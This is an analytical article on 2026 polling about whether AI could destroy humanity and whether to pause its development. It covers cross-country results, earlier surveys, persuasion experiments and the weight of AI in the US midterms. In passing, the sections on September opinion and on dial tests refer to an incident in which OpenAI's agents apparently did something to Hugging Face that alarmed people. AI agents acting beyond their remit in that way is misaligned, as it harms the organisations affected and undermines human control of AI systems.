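On the evidence so far, the reply better describes the public's first choice. When Americans can choose between heavy regulation, slower progress and a halt, they tend to prefer regulation or slower progress. But the reply is wrong if it means that support for a pause is only a product of wording. Nearly half of respondents chose to stop for now when the alternative was to continue for significant benefits, and many who would have preferred a slowdown evidently found a pause more acceptable than carrying on.

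The two positions also differ less when the rules are binding. Verasight's respondents supported a pause until regulation is stronger, which makes the pause a way of getting rules. Most of Bryson Gillette's respondents would either never allow expert-level AI or allow it only once someone has confirmed that it can be controlled. If a government wrote that into law and companies could not meet the test, they would have to stop developing such systems, which would in effect be a pause.

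A pollster could find out how many people would accept that by randomly splitting a sample into groups and asking each a slightly different question. One group would choose between pausing and continuing, and another would also have the option of slowing down. A third would be told that China had agreed to the same limits, and a fourth that it had refused. The differences between the groups would show how much support for a pause depends on the lack of a middle option and how much the fear of stopping alone affects it.

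## The same questions in six countries

Some Americans may hesitate to choose a pause because they expect other countries to carry on. For the Politico poll, Public First also put the same questions to adults in the United Kingdom, Germany, Spain, Canada and France. It interviewed more than 2,000 people in each country on 13–15 September 2026, the same three days as in the United States. The published margin of error is 2.2 points for each country.

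In all six countries, more people wanted to pause AI development than to continue it. *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (Molotov, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the poll, puts support for a pause at between 45.1% and 50.8%, depending on the country, and support for continuing at between 30.6% and 39.8%. Even the lowest figure for a pause is 5.3 points above the highest figure for continuing. If both figures came from the same country, the lead there would only just exceed the margin of error, which is about 5.2 points after allowing for weighting.

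### The results by country

The news reports give separate results on the risk and on a pause for only two of the six countries, the United States and France. Levy (2026) gives the French figures, from 2,094 adults, in *IA avancée*. Only the ranges are public for the other four countries.

| Answer | United States | France | Range in six countries | Six-country average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 12.2% | – | 12% |
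| Significant risk | 20% | 23.5% | – | – |
| Moderate risk | 26% | 26.6% | – | 25.8% |
| At least a moderate risk | 63% | 62.3% | 55–65% | – |
| Very small risk or none | 22% | – | 22–33% | – |
| Pause | 48% | 48.3% | 45.1–50.8% | – |
| Continue | 31% | 33.4% | 30.6–39.8% | – |

Loupia reports that Germans and Spaniards were clearly less likely than people in the other four countries to see at least a moderate risk, so the lowest figure, 55%, must come from Germany or Spain. The highest, 65%, is above the American and French figures, so it probably comes from the United Kingdom or Canada.

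### Where the United States stands out

Americans were unusually likely to call destruction "almost certain", at 17% compared with an average of about 11% in the other five countries and 12% across all six. The 6-point gap is too large to be due to chance with samples of this size. Molotov's wording of the answer, that humanity "will almost certainly be destroyed", also suggests that these respondents were predicting the end of humanity and not just saying that AI could cause it.

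The United States also had the lowest share of people who saw little or no risk, and the lowest or very nearly the lowest share who wanted to continue. But its support for a pause was in the middle of the range. This may be partly because the extra Americans who chose "almost certain" would have chosen "significant" in another country and wanted a pause either way. The two strongest answers together made up 37% of responses in the United States and 36% in France.

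Careless respondents could also produce this pattern if the American panel contained more of them than the French one. If 5% of the American respondents carelessly clicked "almost certain" every time, excluding them would lower the American figure to 12.6%, almost the same as in France. The gap on "almost certain" is therefore weak evidence that Americans are more fatalistic.

The six countries may not differ at all in their support for a pause. The gap between the highest and the lowest was 5.7 points. If opinion were identical everywhere, six samples of this size would usually show a gap of 3 or 4 points, after allowing for weighting, and about one time in twenty the gap would be 5.8 points or more. The gaps on continuing (9 points) and on the risk (about 10 points) are too wide to be chance.

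In the country where support for continuing was highest, the extra support seems to have come mostly from people who would have been undecided elsewhere. There, 39.8% wanted to continue and at least 45.1% wanted a pause, so at most 15% chose neither, compared with 21% in the United States. Support for continuing was 9 points higher than in the United States, but support for a pause was at most 3 points lower.

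### Accepting a delay

Public First also asked people in other countries whether they would let their own country fall behind to make AI safer. Levy reports that 42.6% of French respondents said they would and 40.2% said they would not, a difference within the margin of error. In the United Kingdom and Canada, about 53% said they would.

The British and Canadian figures are surprising because support for a pause, which involved no national disadvantage, did not exceed 50.8% in any country. The likely explanation is again that some people accept going slower but reject stopping. Also, in Levy's paraphrase, the delay leads to "more responsible and safer" AI, which is more attractive than the reduced risks in the pause answer.

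People in Britain and Canada may also have less to lose from falling behind, because the leading American companies are already well ahead of theirs. That would fit the even split among Americans, but it doesn't explain the tie in France.

A separate German poll suggests the same preference for slowing down. *Große Mehrheit für Pause in der KI-Entwicklung* (2026), a report by the news agency epd, states that a large majority of Germans supported the call to slow AI development in the week of the Politico fieldwork. The headline uses the word "pause" for this, but at most 50.8% of Germans chose an actual pause in Public First's poll.

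### Party differences in Europe and Canada

Molotov writes that Politico observed wariness about the speed of AI development across party lines, especially in Europe and Canada. France is the only one of these countries with published figures by party. There, 55.8% of those who voted for the New Popular Front, an alliance of left-wing parties, supported a pause, as did 50.6% of those who voted for Ensemble, President Emmanuel Macron's centrist alliance, and 48.4% of those who voted for the far-right National Rally.

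The 7-point gap between the French left and far right is about half the 14-point gap between Harris and Trump voters. The French gap may not exist, because with 400 respondents in each group, its margin of error would be about 9 points after weighting. National Rally voters also supported a pause about as much as the French public overall, whereas support among Trump voters was 4 points below the overall American figure.

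Support for a pause was at or above the national figure of 48.3% in all three groups, so it must have been lower on average among supporters of other parties and people who didn't vote. The pattern is similar in the reconstructed US figures, where about 44% of people who voted for neither main candidate supported a pause.

Another French poll, CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA*, found that three quarters of respondents feared losing control of some AI systems. Large majorities across the political spectrum supported compulsory independent audits, stronger legal liability for AI providers and international red lines. CeSIA is an AI safety centre that wants such rules, and measures like these are easy to agree with.

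In France, men and women disagreed more than supporters of different parties did. Half of men (50.3%) but 31% of women said they would not let the country fall behind. If each sex made up half the sample, the margin of error on that 19-point gap would be less than 6 points, even after accounting for weighting.

### How far the countries can be compared

Respondents answered in several languages, and small differences in translation can affect the results. For example, Molotov translates the pause answer into Ukrainian as a need for a pause, while Vesti.az translates it into Russian as a need to slow down. These are journalists' translations, not the wording of the questionnaires. But if the German or Spanish questionnaire had used wording closer to "slow down", the answer would have attracted people who reject a halt.

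The scale of risk is just as hard to translate. Levy calls the second-highest answer a "risque important", which can mean a large risk as well as a significant one. If French respondents saw those words, the French and English answers were not quite equivalent, and the difference between 23.5% in France and 20% in the United States may come from the translation.

People in some countries also choose the ends of a scale more often than people elsewhere with the same opinions. But if Americans simply liked strong answers, they should also have chosen "no risk" more often, and only 7% did, compared with 6.3% in France. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because if the American figure were inflated as much at the bottom of the scale as at the top, it would still be only about 9%, close to the 7% Public First found.

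The panels differ too, as do the traits pollsters can weight by. Public First weighted a British poll for Politico a month earlier by social grade, according to *New Polling for POLITICO* (Walkden, 2026). It would need a substitute for social grade in France or Spain, and a poor one could create part of the gap between countries.

For France, at least, an outside survey provides a rough check on Public First's sample. Levy reports that 22% of the French respondents never used AI and another 14.2% used it less than a few times a month, which leaves 64% who used it more often. Xinhua's *法国调查显示公众对人工智能态度分化明显* (2026) reports that 65% used AI tools in a survey of 1,503 adults by the French pollster Elabe. The definitions of AI use may differ, but Public First's French respondents don't seem to be unusually heavy or light users.

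Public First's average of 12% for people who think destruction is almost certain seems to give each of the six countries the same weight. International pollsters often do this, and Ipsos' *Vivre avec l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) says so explicitly for its average of 11 countries. But the United States has about half of all the adults in the six countries. If Americans, at 17%, counted for half of the average and everyone else, at 11%, counted for the other half, the average would be 14%.

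### Goodwill towards AI

A week after the poll, Gallup published results from 37 countries that seem much more positive. In 34 of them, more adults felt positive about AI than negative (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). In 25 countries, most adults who had heard of AI said it would improve their daily lives. Majorities in only 18 countries expected it to be good for the country as a whole.

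The drop from 25 countries to 18 suggests that people are more hopeful about AI's effect on themselves than on everyone. Public First asked about all of humanity and about the worst possible outcome. Gallup's figure of 34 also counts countries, not people, and positive feelings can outnumber negative ones in a country where many people have neither.

Pew also surveyed 37 countries and published its results two days after the Politico fieldwork ended. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, describes a mixture of concern and excitement, with pessimism about jobs and economic inequality. Someone can enjoy using a chatbot, which Gallup's question about feelings would measure, and still expect it to put people out of work.

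People in the six countries view AI less favorably than Gallup's headline suggests. Two surveys asked people to choose between calling AI a threat and calling it an opportunity. In Elabe's June 2026 survey, 54% of the French saw AI as mainly a threat and 45% as mainly an opportunity. In Research Co.'s *Half of Canadians Perceive Artificial Intelligence as a Threat* (2025), half of Canadian adults called AI a threat to humanity and 37% called it an opportunity.

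Germany is the clearest case of a public that is both hopeful and fearful about AI. *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026), from the German digital industry association Bitkom, reports that nearly half of Germans feared AI could wipe out humanity and 92% wanted an emergency off switch for all AI systems, yet a majority still saw AI as more of an opportunity than a risk. At least 42% must therefore have seen AI as mainly an opportunity and also wanted the off switch (92 plus 50 minus 100). Support for strong safeguards was clearly common among the hopeful, though they could be different people from those who feared extinction.

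The pause answer, which includes the words "good enough", suits such people well because they would give up only a more powerful successor that they haven't asked for. People can also expect benefits from AI and see a moderate risk of disaster, just as they can drive to work and want speed limits.

### Harm now and danger later

A survey by the pollster Mandate shows that people's opinions about AI's present effects are a poor guide to their fears for the future. Mandate questioned nearly 14,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and seven continental European countries. Half of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI was already having a negative effect on society, compared with 35% in continental Europe, according to an opinion article in Social Europe. YouGov's *English-speaking western countries more negative about AI than western Europeans*, a survey that covers all six of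 Public First's countries, found a similar divide.

France is an exception to the pattern. It belongs to the less negative group in both surveys, and 44% of Mandate's French respondents were neutral or didn't know what to think of AI's merits. Yet the French were about as likely as Americans to see at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Perhaps people who haven't noticed much harm from AI can still believe the warnings about future systems.

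Social Europe explains the divide partly by what people experience at home. In Mandate's survey, 63% of Americans said a data centre next door would be bad news, two to three times the share in the European countries. The article also argues that left-wing hostility to AI is Anglo-American and not European, since most people on the left in Hungary, Poland and Spain gave positive or neutral answers. Public First's French results are weak evidence against this. Left-wing voters there were the keenest on a pause, but the gap may be chance, and people can want a pause without judging AI harmful.

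Another explanation is that people fear what they haven't tried. Levy reports that in every country except Spain, at least a third of adults rarely or never used AI. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, an American group, sees a typical technology panic, in which people become afraid before they have much experience of the technology. He expects that experience to grow. The Spanish results support this explanation. In Mandate's survey, 65% of Spaniards used a chatbot every week, compared with 47% of Americans and 37% of Britons, and Spaniards were among the least likely to see a serious risk.

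Young French people contradict the theory that using AI reduces fear of it. Only 4.8% of those aged 18 to 24 never used AI, but 55.3% wanted a pause, the highest share of any age group. If they made up a tenth of the sample, chance alone could explain their 7-point lead over the national figure. But if the theory were right, the heaviest users should be clearly less willing to pause. Germans don't fit it either, since at least a third of them rarely or never used AI and they still worried less than the French.

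Growing familiarity with AI has also made people more hopeful without removing their fears. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who agreed that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Great Britain, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses Ipsos data. Ipsos (2026) found that most Germans used AI but did not trust it. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports rising worry in Britain.

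### Six wealthy Western countries

The six countries are all rich Western democracies and together have about 8% of the world's people. In their review, Dreksler and colleagues warn against applying findings from North America and Europe to other regions, because attitudes to AI can vary greatly between cultures. A family that hopes AI will provide a doctor or tutor they could never otherwise afford may be much less willing to call today's systems good enough.

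Three months earlier, Public First had interviewed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Vietnam, and just over a third of them ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, GZERO Media (2026) reports. That combined result doesn't show how concern varied between countries, and people can be concerned about AI without expecting it to destroy humanity.

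Neither survey covered China, the rival American pollsters usually name when they ask about falling behind. The September results show that a joint pause would have considerable public support among America's allies, but not whether Chinese people would want one.

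## Whether warnings from AI leaders changed opinion

Public First interviewed people in all six countries within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation and just after Amodei's essay. Their answers could reflect views they had held for months or a reaction to a frightening week, and such a reaction might fade.

The best test would be the same question asked before 8 September, but news reports of the poll mention no earlier result.

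### Whether the leaders meant it

Public First also asked whether AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity believe what they say. According to The Express Tribune, about half of Americans said they do, while 26% called the warnings marketing meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Roughly a quarter chose neither answer.

A warning changes a person's opinion only if that person hears it, trusts it, thinks it is correct and did not already agree. Landymore describes Americans as "buying" the leaders' claims, but believing that the leaders are sincere does not mean being persuaded by them. Someone could think Amodei is honest but mistaken, or could already have feared AI before September, since seeing *The Terminator*.

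People who already think AI is dangerous will find a warning about it easier to believe. So even if the respondents who trusted the leaders also saw the most risk, that would not prove the leaders had convinced them.

In the poll, 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk and 50% said that the leaders believed their own warnings, so at least 13% saw such a risk without saying that the leaders believed their warnings. Their fear must be based partly on something else, such as their own experience of AI or warnings from other people.

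The two answers also leave out the possibility that an executive sincerely fears AI and notices that saying so makes the company look important. Respondents who thought this had to pick the answer that matched half of their view or choose neither.

### Whose interests the warnings serve

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes the argument behind the marketing answer, which is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI and distracts people from the harm that AI does today. The paper questions whether the talk causes the investment. It suggests a simpler explanation, that the success of ChatGPT attracted investors and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. The paper also points to agreements that OpenAI used to restrict discussion of harms of every kind. A company that wanted to use extinction as a distraction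 would have little reason to discourage people from discussing it.

Some critics of extinction talk work outside AI companies. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in a survey of AI researchers and later regretted it because of its questions on human extinction. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he calls vague ideas about extinction a "smokescreen" that distracts from more urgent problems.

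The main reply is that people with no AI products to sell give the same warning. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) notes that leading AI scientists as well as chief executives signed a statement in May 2023 that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It also cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. Coxon criticised both companies that had employed him.

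Outsiders have interests too, such as research funding and book sales, but a university scientist usually gains nothing when Anthropic's valuation rises. The reply therefore refutes the claim that the warnings are only marketing. It does not show that they are correct, and with a median estimate of 5%, most of those researchers thought such an outcome unlikely.

People who distrust AI companies may still believe their warnings. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five people in Britain say they are not fans of the AI giants. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of five countries in which 42% thought that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. Someone who distrusts a company may hear its warning as a boast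 about a powerful product or as an admission that the product is dangerous. The second interpretation could be one reason why half of Americans believed the leaders.

### Opinion before September

Americans had become more negative about AI before Coxon resigned on 8 September. Gallup and Bentley University have asked them since 2023 whether AI does more harm than good. The share who said so fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Gallup had published these results by 7 September.

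The change was largest among people aged 18 to 29. In that group, the share who saw more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Their trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in the last year. Among all adults, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% to 79%.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed its probability panel twice in 2026, which helps to date the change. It interviewed 1,330 people in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, with 1,241 taking part both times. The table shows its results alongside those of Gallup and the Quinnipiac University Poll.

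| Survey | Answer | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup and Bentley University | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's impact on the United States will be negative | 42% (February–March 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) |
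| Annenberg Public Policy Center | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% (February–March 2026) | 68% (June–July 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |

These surveys suggest that general opinion of AI became less favorable mostly between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026, and barely moved after that. The small drop in the share of Annenberg respondents with a negative outlook is within the margin of error, and the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 2.

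Opposition to local data centres grew by 12 points in the same four months, well beyond chance. A change in who took part cannot explain the rise, because the Annenberg Public Policy Center found an increase of 12.5 points, with a margin of error of 3.6 points, among the 1,241 people it interviewed in both waves. Opinion about AI can therefore change quickly when people face something concrete, such as a building site near their home, while their general outlook stays the same.

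A total can also stay stable while people change their minds in opposite directions. The correlation between people's first and second answers about AI's impact on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position and 0 would mean that the first answer did not help predict the second. Some of the change between answers is careless answering, but a good number of people seem to have no fixed view, and a week of alarming news could sway them most easily.

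Annenberg did not ask about extinction, so these surveys provide only background. The best evidence on extinction from before September is the October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll, in which 53% thought AI would likely destroy humanity someday and 63% thought it would likely become too advanced for humans to control (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). A majority therefore accepted the central premise of Coxon's and Amodei's warnings eleven months before they gave them.

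Earlier warnings seem to have had little lasting effect. In November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues found that about 60% of people in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI, and that this share had held steady through three years of prominent warnings. They want the public to mobilise against AI risks, so they had no reason to play down the warnings' success. However, the polls they cite did not all use the same question.

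### September and the weeks after it

YouGov found American concern "rising quickly" in its poll of 18–21 September, so the news probably added to it. But a rise between July and September could come from the Hugging Face incident, the leaders' warnings or both, because the full extent of the incident became public in late July or August, after Annenberg's second wave had ended. YouGov also found that concern about the end of humanity has grown among liberals since 2023, but this does not separate the two effects either.

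The British evidence has the same problem, because worry about AI was already high before the September warnings. YouGov reported that month, in an article responding to that week's warnings, that Britons were increasingly worried about AI. But in December 2025, when YouGov asked 1,287 UK adults whether they were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, 75% were, including 29% who were very concerned. That is higher than the share who saw at least a moderate risk in any of Public First's six countries in September 2026. The questions differ, so this does not mean that British fear fell, but the December result makes it unlikely that the September warnings created it.

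King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), published on 10 July, reports that 42% of Britons were already deliberately limiting their AI use, largely because of privacy and security. In September, Ipsos (2026) reported record anxiety about technology in Britain when it previewed a large international survey due out at the end of the month. The survey interviews probably took place before Coxon resigned, and the finding covers technology in general, not just AI.

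Concern continued after the headlines faded. Quinnipiac's 73% came two weeks after the Politico poll, and in October YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported that the public was still worried and that half of them used AI every week. Those concerns were mainly about privacy and trust, though, so they are little guide to views on extinction. The comparison Roser published in November includes surveys from March and June, so it cannot show whether September's alarm lasted.

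### Experiments with extinction headlines

An experiment can isolate the effect of a warning by choosing at random who sees it. If the groups are large, they will be similar in other ways, so a clear difference in their answers probably comes from what they read.

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three such experiments online in 2024, with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second in May, and 4,800 Americans for the third in June. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so the groups' texts would differ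 in content but not style.

Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause various outcomes, or to be capable of causing them. The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines compared with reading nothing.

| Experiment | Scale | AI can cause existential risks | AI can cause immediate harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.18 |
| June 2024 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | +0.12 |
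| June 2024 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | +0.14 |

Only the two February effects and the +0.25 effect from June are statistically significant after the researchers adjust for having tested 69 hypotheses, some of which would appear true by chance.

These effects are modest. A rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one step while the rest did not move. If the September news had the same effect on Public First's scale, and moved 28% of the people at each step, then calculating back from the published answers, about 58% would have seen at least a moderate risk before the news, 5 points lower than the 63% in the poll.

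That estimate is only a rough guide. September's news was far heavier than the experiment's five headlines, and some of it came from people who build AI. But everyone in the experiment's group read the warnings just before answering, while some of Public First's respondents had missed the news or had heard Trump dismiss it. Still, the estimate is consistent with the Yahoo/YouGov poll, which puts the whole rise since October 2025 at no more than about 10 points. If both are roughly right, a majority of Americans already saw at least a moderate risk before 8 September.

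Hoes and Gilardi designed the experiments mainly to test the smokescreen argument, and found little support for it. People who read about extinction did not consistently worry less about immediate harms, and in February they worried slightly more. In May, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment and did not recur in June. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts this as evidence about individuals but adds that extinction talk could still divert funding, expertise or the attention of regulators.

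People who know little about AI risk seem easiest to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and debate at Harvard University in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among 89 people who answered the same survey before and after, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those with little prior knowledge, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised their estimate, and 20% lowered it.

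The event had no control group, and its audience was very different from the general public, giving even odds of catastrophe before the speakers began. Some people may also have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted. Still, the difference between newcomers and experts is consistent with another study. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and had them read articles on AI safety. Their concern rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance.

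### Executives and incidents

Just before September, the research company Engagious used dial tests to compare the leaders' warnings with the Hugging Face incident. In a dial test, members of a focus group turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it. The groups consisted of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

In late July, Engagious tested the argument that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not, according to the company's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). For the August groups, the company replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Risks that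 had seemed like conjecture in July now seemed plausible.

Focus groups are small, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. But it could explain why concern about the end of humanity grew among liberals and not among conservatives in YouGov's polls. If conservatives discount what AI executives say, and most people had not followed the Hugging Face story, a month dominated by warnings from executives and a former employee would mainly raise concern among liberals.

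A message can also make people more worried without making them do anything. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Each participant saw random sets of four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, such as by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and messages about extinction ranked last overall. The test compared messages only with one another, so it does not contradict Hoes and Gilardi's finding that extinction headlines raise the perceived risk.

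### How long an effect lasts

Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions once and report no later survey of the same people, so their experiments cannot show how long the effect lasted. Research on persuasion about other subjects suggests that it would shrink. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes experiments in which people discussed an issue with either an AI system or a human persuader. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, the researchers contacted 2,782 of these people again. The AI systems' effect had shrunk to 14% of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

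If the September news added 5 points to the 63% and faded at the same rate, less than 1 point would remain by the summer of 2027. But news keeps coming, unlike a single conversation. Another incident like the one at Hugging Face could renew the effect before it fades, and people who hear a warning many times may adopt it as their own view.

Public First could repeat the question in one of its monthly US polls when AI is less in the news. A result in the high fifties would fit a temporary rise of about the size the experiments suggest. If the figure stayed near 63% through several months with little news about AI, the September poll would seem much more likely to have recorded what Americans already thought.

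## How much the fear weighs in priorities and votes

Many Americans tell pollsters that AI may end humanity, but few name AI among their main concerns. The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high.

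These figures imply that about 2% of voters (27 minus 25) both thought extinction likely and made AI a top issue. They were 7% of those who thought extinction likely. Another 4% of voters made AI a top issue without thinking extinction likely, or 5.5% of the 73% who did not think it likely. The gap between 7% and 5.5% is within the margin of error, so expecting AI to kill everyone made little or no difference to whether a voter treated AI as a priority.

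It would be too strong to say that voters don't care about AI, because they could pick only two issues. Someone who chose living costs and health care may have put AI third. The poll also came before the Hugging Face incident and the September warnings.

The 27% is far below the 63% in the Politico poll, mainly because "likely" is a stricter test than "at least a moderate risk". If people who think extinction is likely seldom make AI a top issue, people who see only a moderate risk probably seldom do either.

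### Priorities after September

AI still ranked low after the September warnings. In an October NBC News poll, 3% of voters called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). In The Argument's June poll, 6% put AI first or second. If they were evenly split, 3% put it first, so the October figure gives no sign of a jump, although data centres are a narrower subject than AI.

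On 31 October, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported a recent Pew survey in which AI came 11th of 16 issues in importance to voters, with the economy first. The day before the election, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported an AP-NORC survey that also put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked people what had driven their vote, and AI came last, at 1% (Cygnal founder Brent Buchanan, quoted in Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026).

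One result seems to contradict all of these. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the politics of AI, reports that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote.

| Date | Poll | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2026 | The Argument, in Jain | AI is one of the voter's two top issues | 6% |
| October 2026 | NBC News, in Reason | AI data centres are the country's most important issue | 3% |
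| Autumn 2026 | Pew, in Xinhua | Importance of AI among 16 issues | 11th |
| November 2026 | Cygnal, in Mills | AI drove the vote | 1% |
| November 2026 | NBC exit poll, in Gage | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor | 56% |

Cygnal's 1% and the exit poll's 56% can both be right, because Cygnal ranked AI against other issues, while a voter in the exit poll could call AI a major factor and say the same about prices, health care and Trump. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most crucial issue. This may not be independent confirmation, since American television networks have often shared one exit poll.

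Salience is an issue's importance relative to other issues, so the rankings measure it better than the exit poll does. But people can rank an issue low and still be unhappy about it. When Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, respondents placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers.

### Why the fear might not become a priority

Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued in a discussion of the poll that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see an effect on their own lives. The same poll offers some support for this, since voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI.

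Expecting extinction to be far off would have a similar effect. Someone who expects it in a century has more urgent things to vote about, and in the 2023 Rethink Priorities poll far more people thought extinction likely within fifty years than within ten. If distance is the reason, people who expect extinction within ten years should rank AI much higher than people who expect it later. A pollster could check this by asking the same respondents when they expect extinction and what their top issues are.

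Others may feel helpless. Voters who believe that companies and rival countries will build dangerous systems whatever Congress does have little reason to base their vote on AI. If helplessness is the reason, AI should rank higher among people who think laws can reduce the risk. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told a Newsweek panel that voters felt the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control, and were not angry about any one thing AI was doing. That is some evidence of helplessness, though Mamo was describing unease about change in general.

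Many respondents may also have had no opinion about extinction until the pollster asked, and made one up on the spot. Jerusalem Demsas, The Argument's editor, said that public opinion on AI is still forming. Such answers should change when a pollster asks the same people again a few weeks later, and should predict little else about them. The near match between 7% and 5.5% fits this explanation, but a sincere belief in a distant or unstoppable danger could also produce it. Repeat interviews would help distinguish the two explanations, but Annenberg's two rounds in 2026 did not cover extinction.

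Finally, people may trust others to deal with the problem, as airline passengers leave safety to engineers and inspectors. If so, the voters with the most confidence in government and AI companies should rank AI lowest. This explanation looks the weakest, because most respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll in October said that Trump and Congress did not take AI risks seriously. In an earlier survey of five countries, more people doubted than believed that AI developers had the public's interests in mind.

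AI may not stay a low priority for voters. Jain compared it with abortion. Polls showed that ending Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling in 2022. Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make AI matter to voters in the same way.

### The AI issues in the campaign

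Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on 3 November 2026, seven weeks after the Politico poll. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and utility bills that they blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*.

Data centres attracted the most attention. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against data centres or technology companies, according to an analysis quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026). PBS News reported in *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia also had hard-line positions on data centres in their platforms. Most Republican candidates still supported construction, with limited regulation.

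In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews unseated Senator Darlene Graham after running advertisements that called her "Data Center Darline". Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes how they accused Graham of caring more about the president's data centre than about living costs. The advertisements were about prices and loyalty to Trump as much as about AI. In Michigan, young union members told Mamo that they feared for the careers they were just beginning.

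Few of these issues have much to do with extinction. A voter could agree with every advertisement and still think AI poses no danger to humanity.

### How the campaign groups fared

Super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates, spent money on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Gage puts their spending at $72.3 million by 6 November, with $27.9 million from groups that want light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules.

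The main group on the industry's side was Leading the Future, backed by the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* reported that Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side, Public First Action. This American campaign group is a different organization from the pollster Public First.

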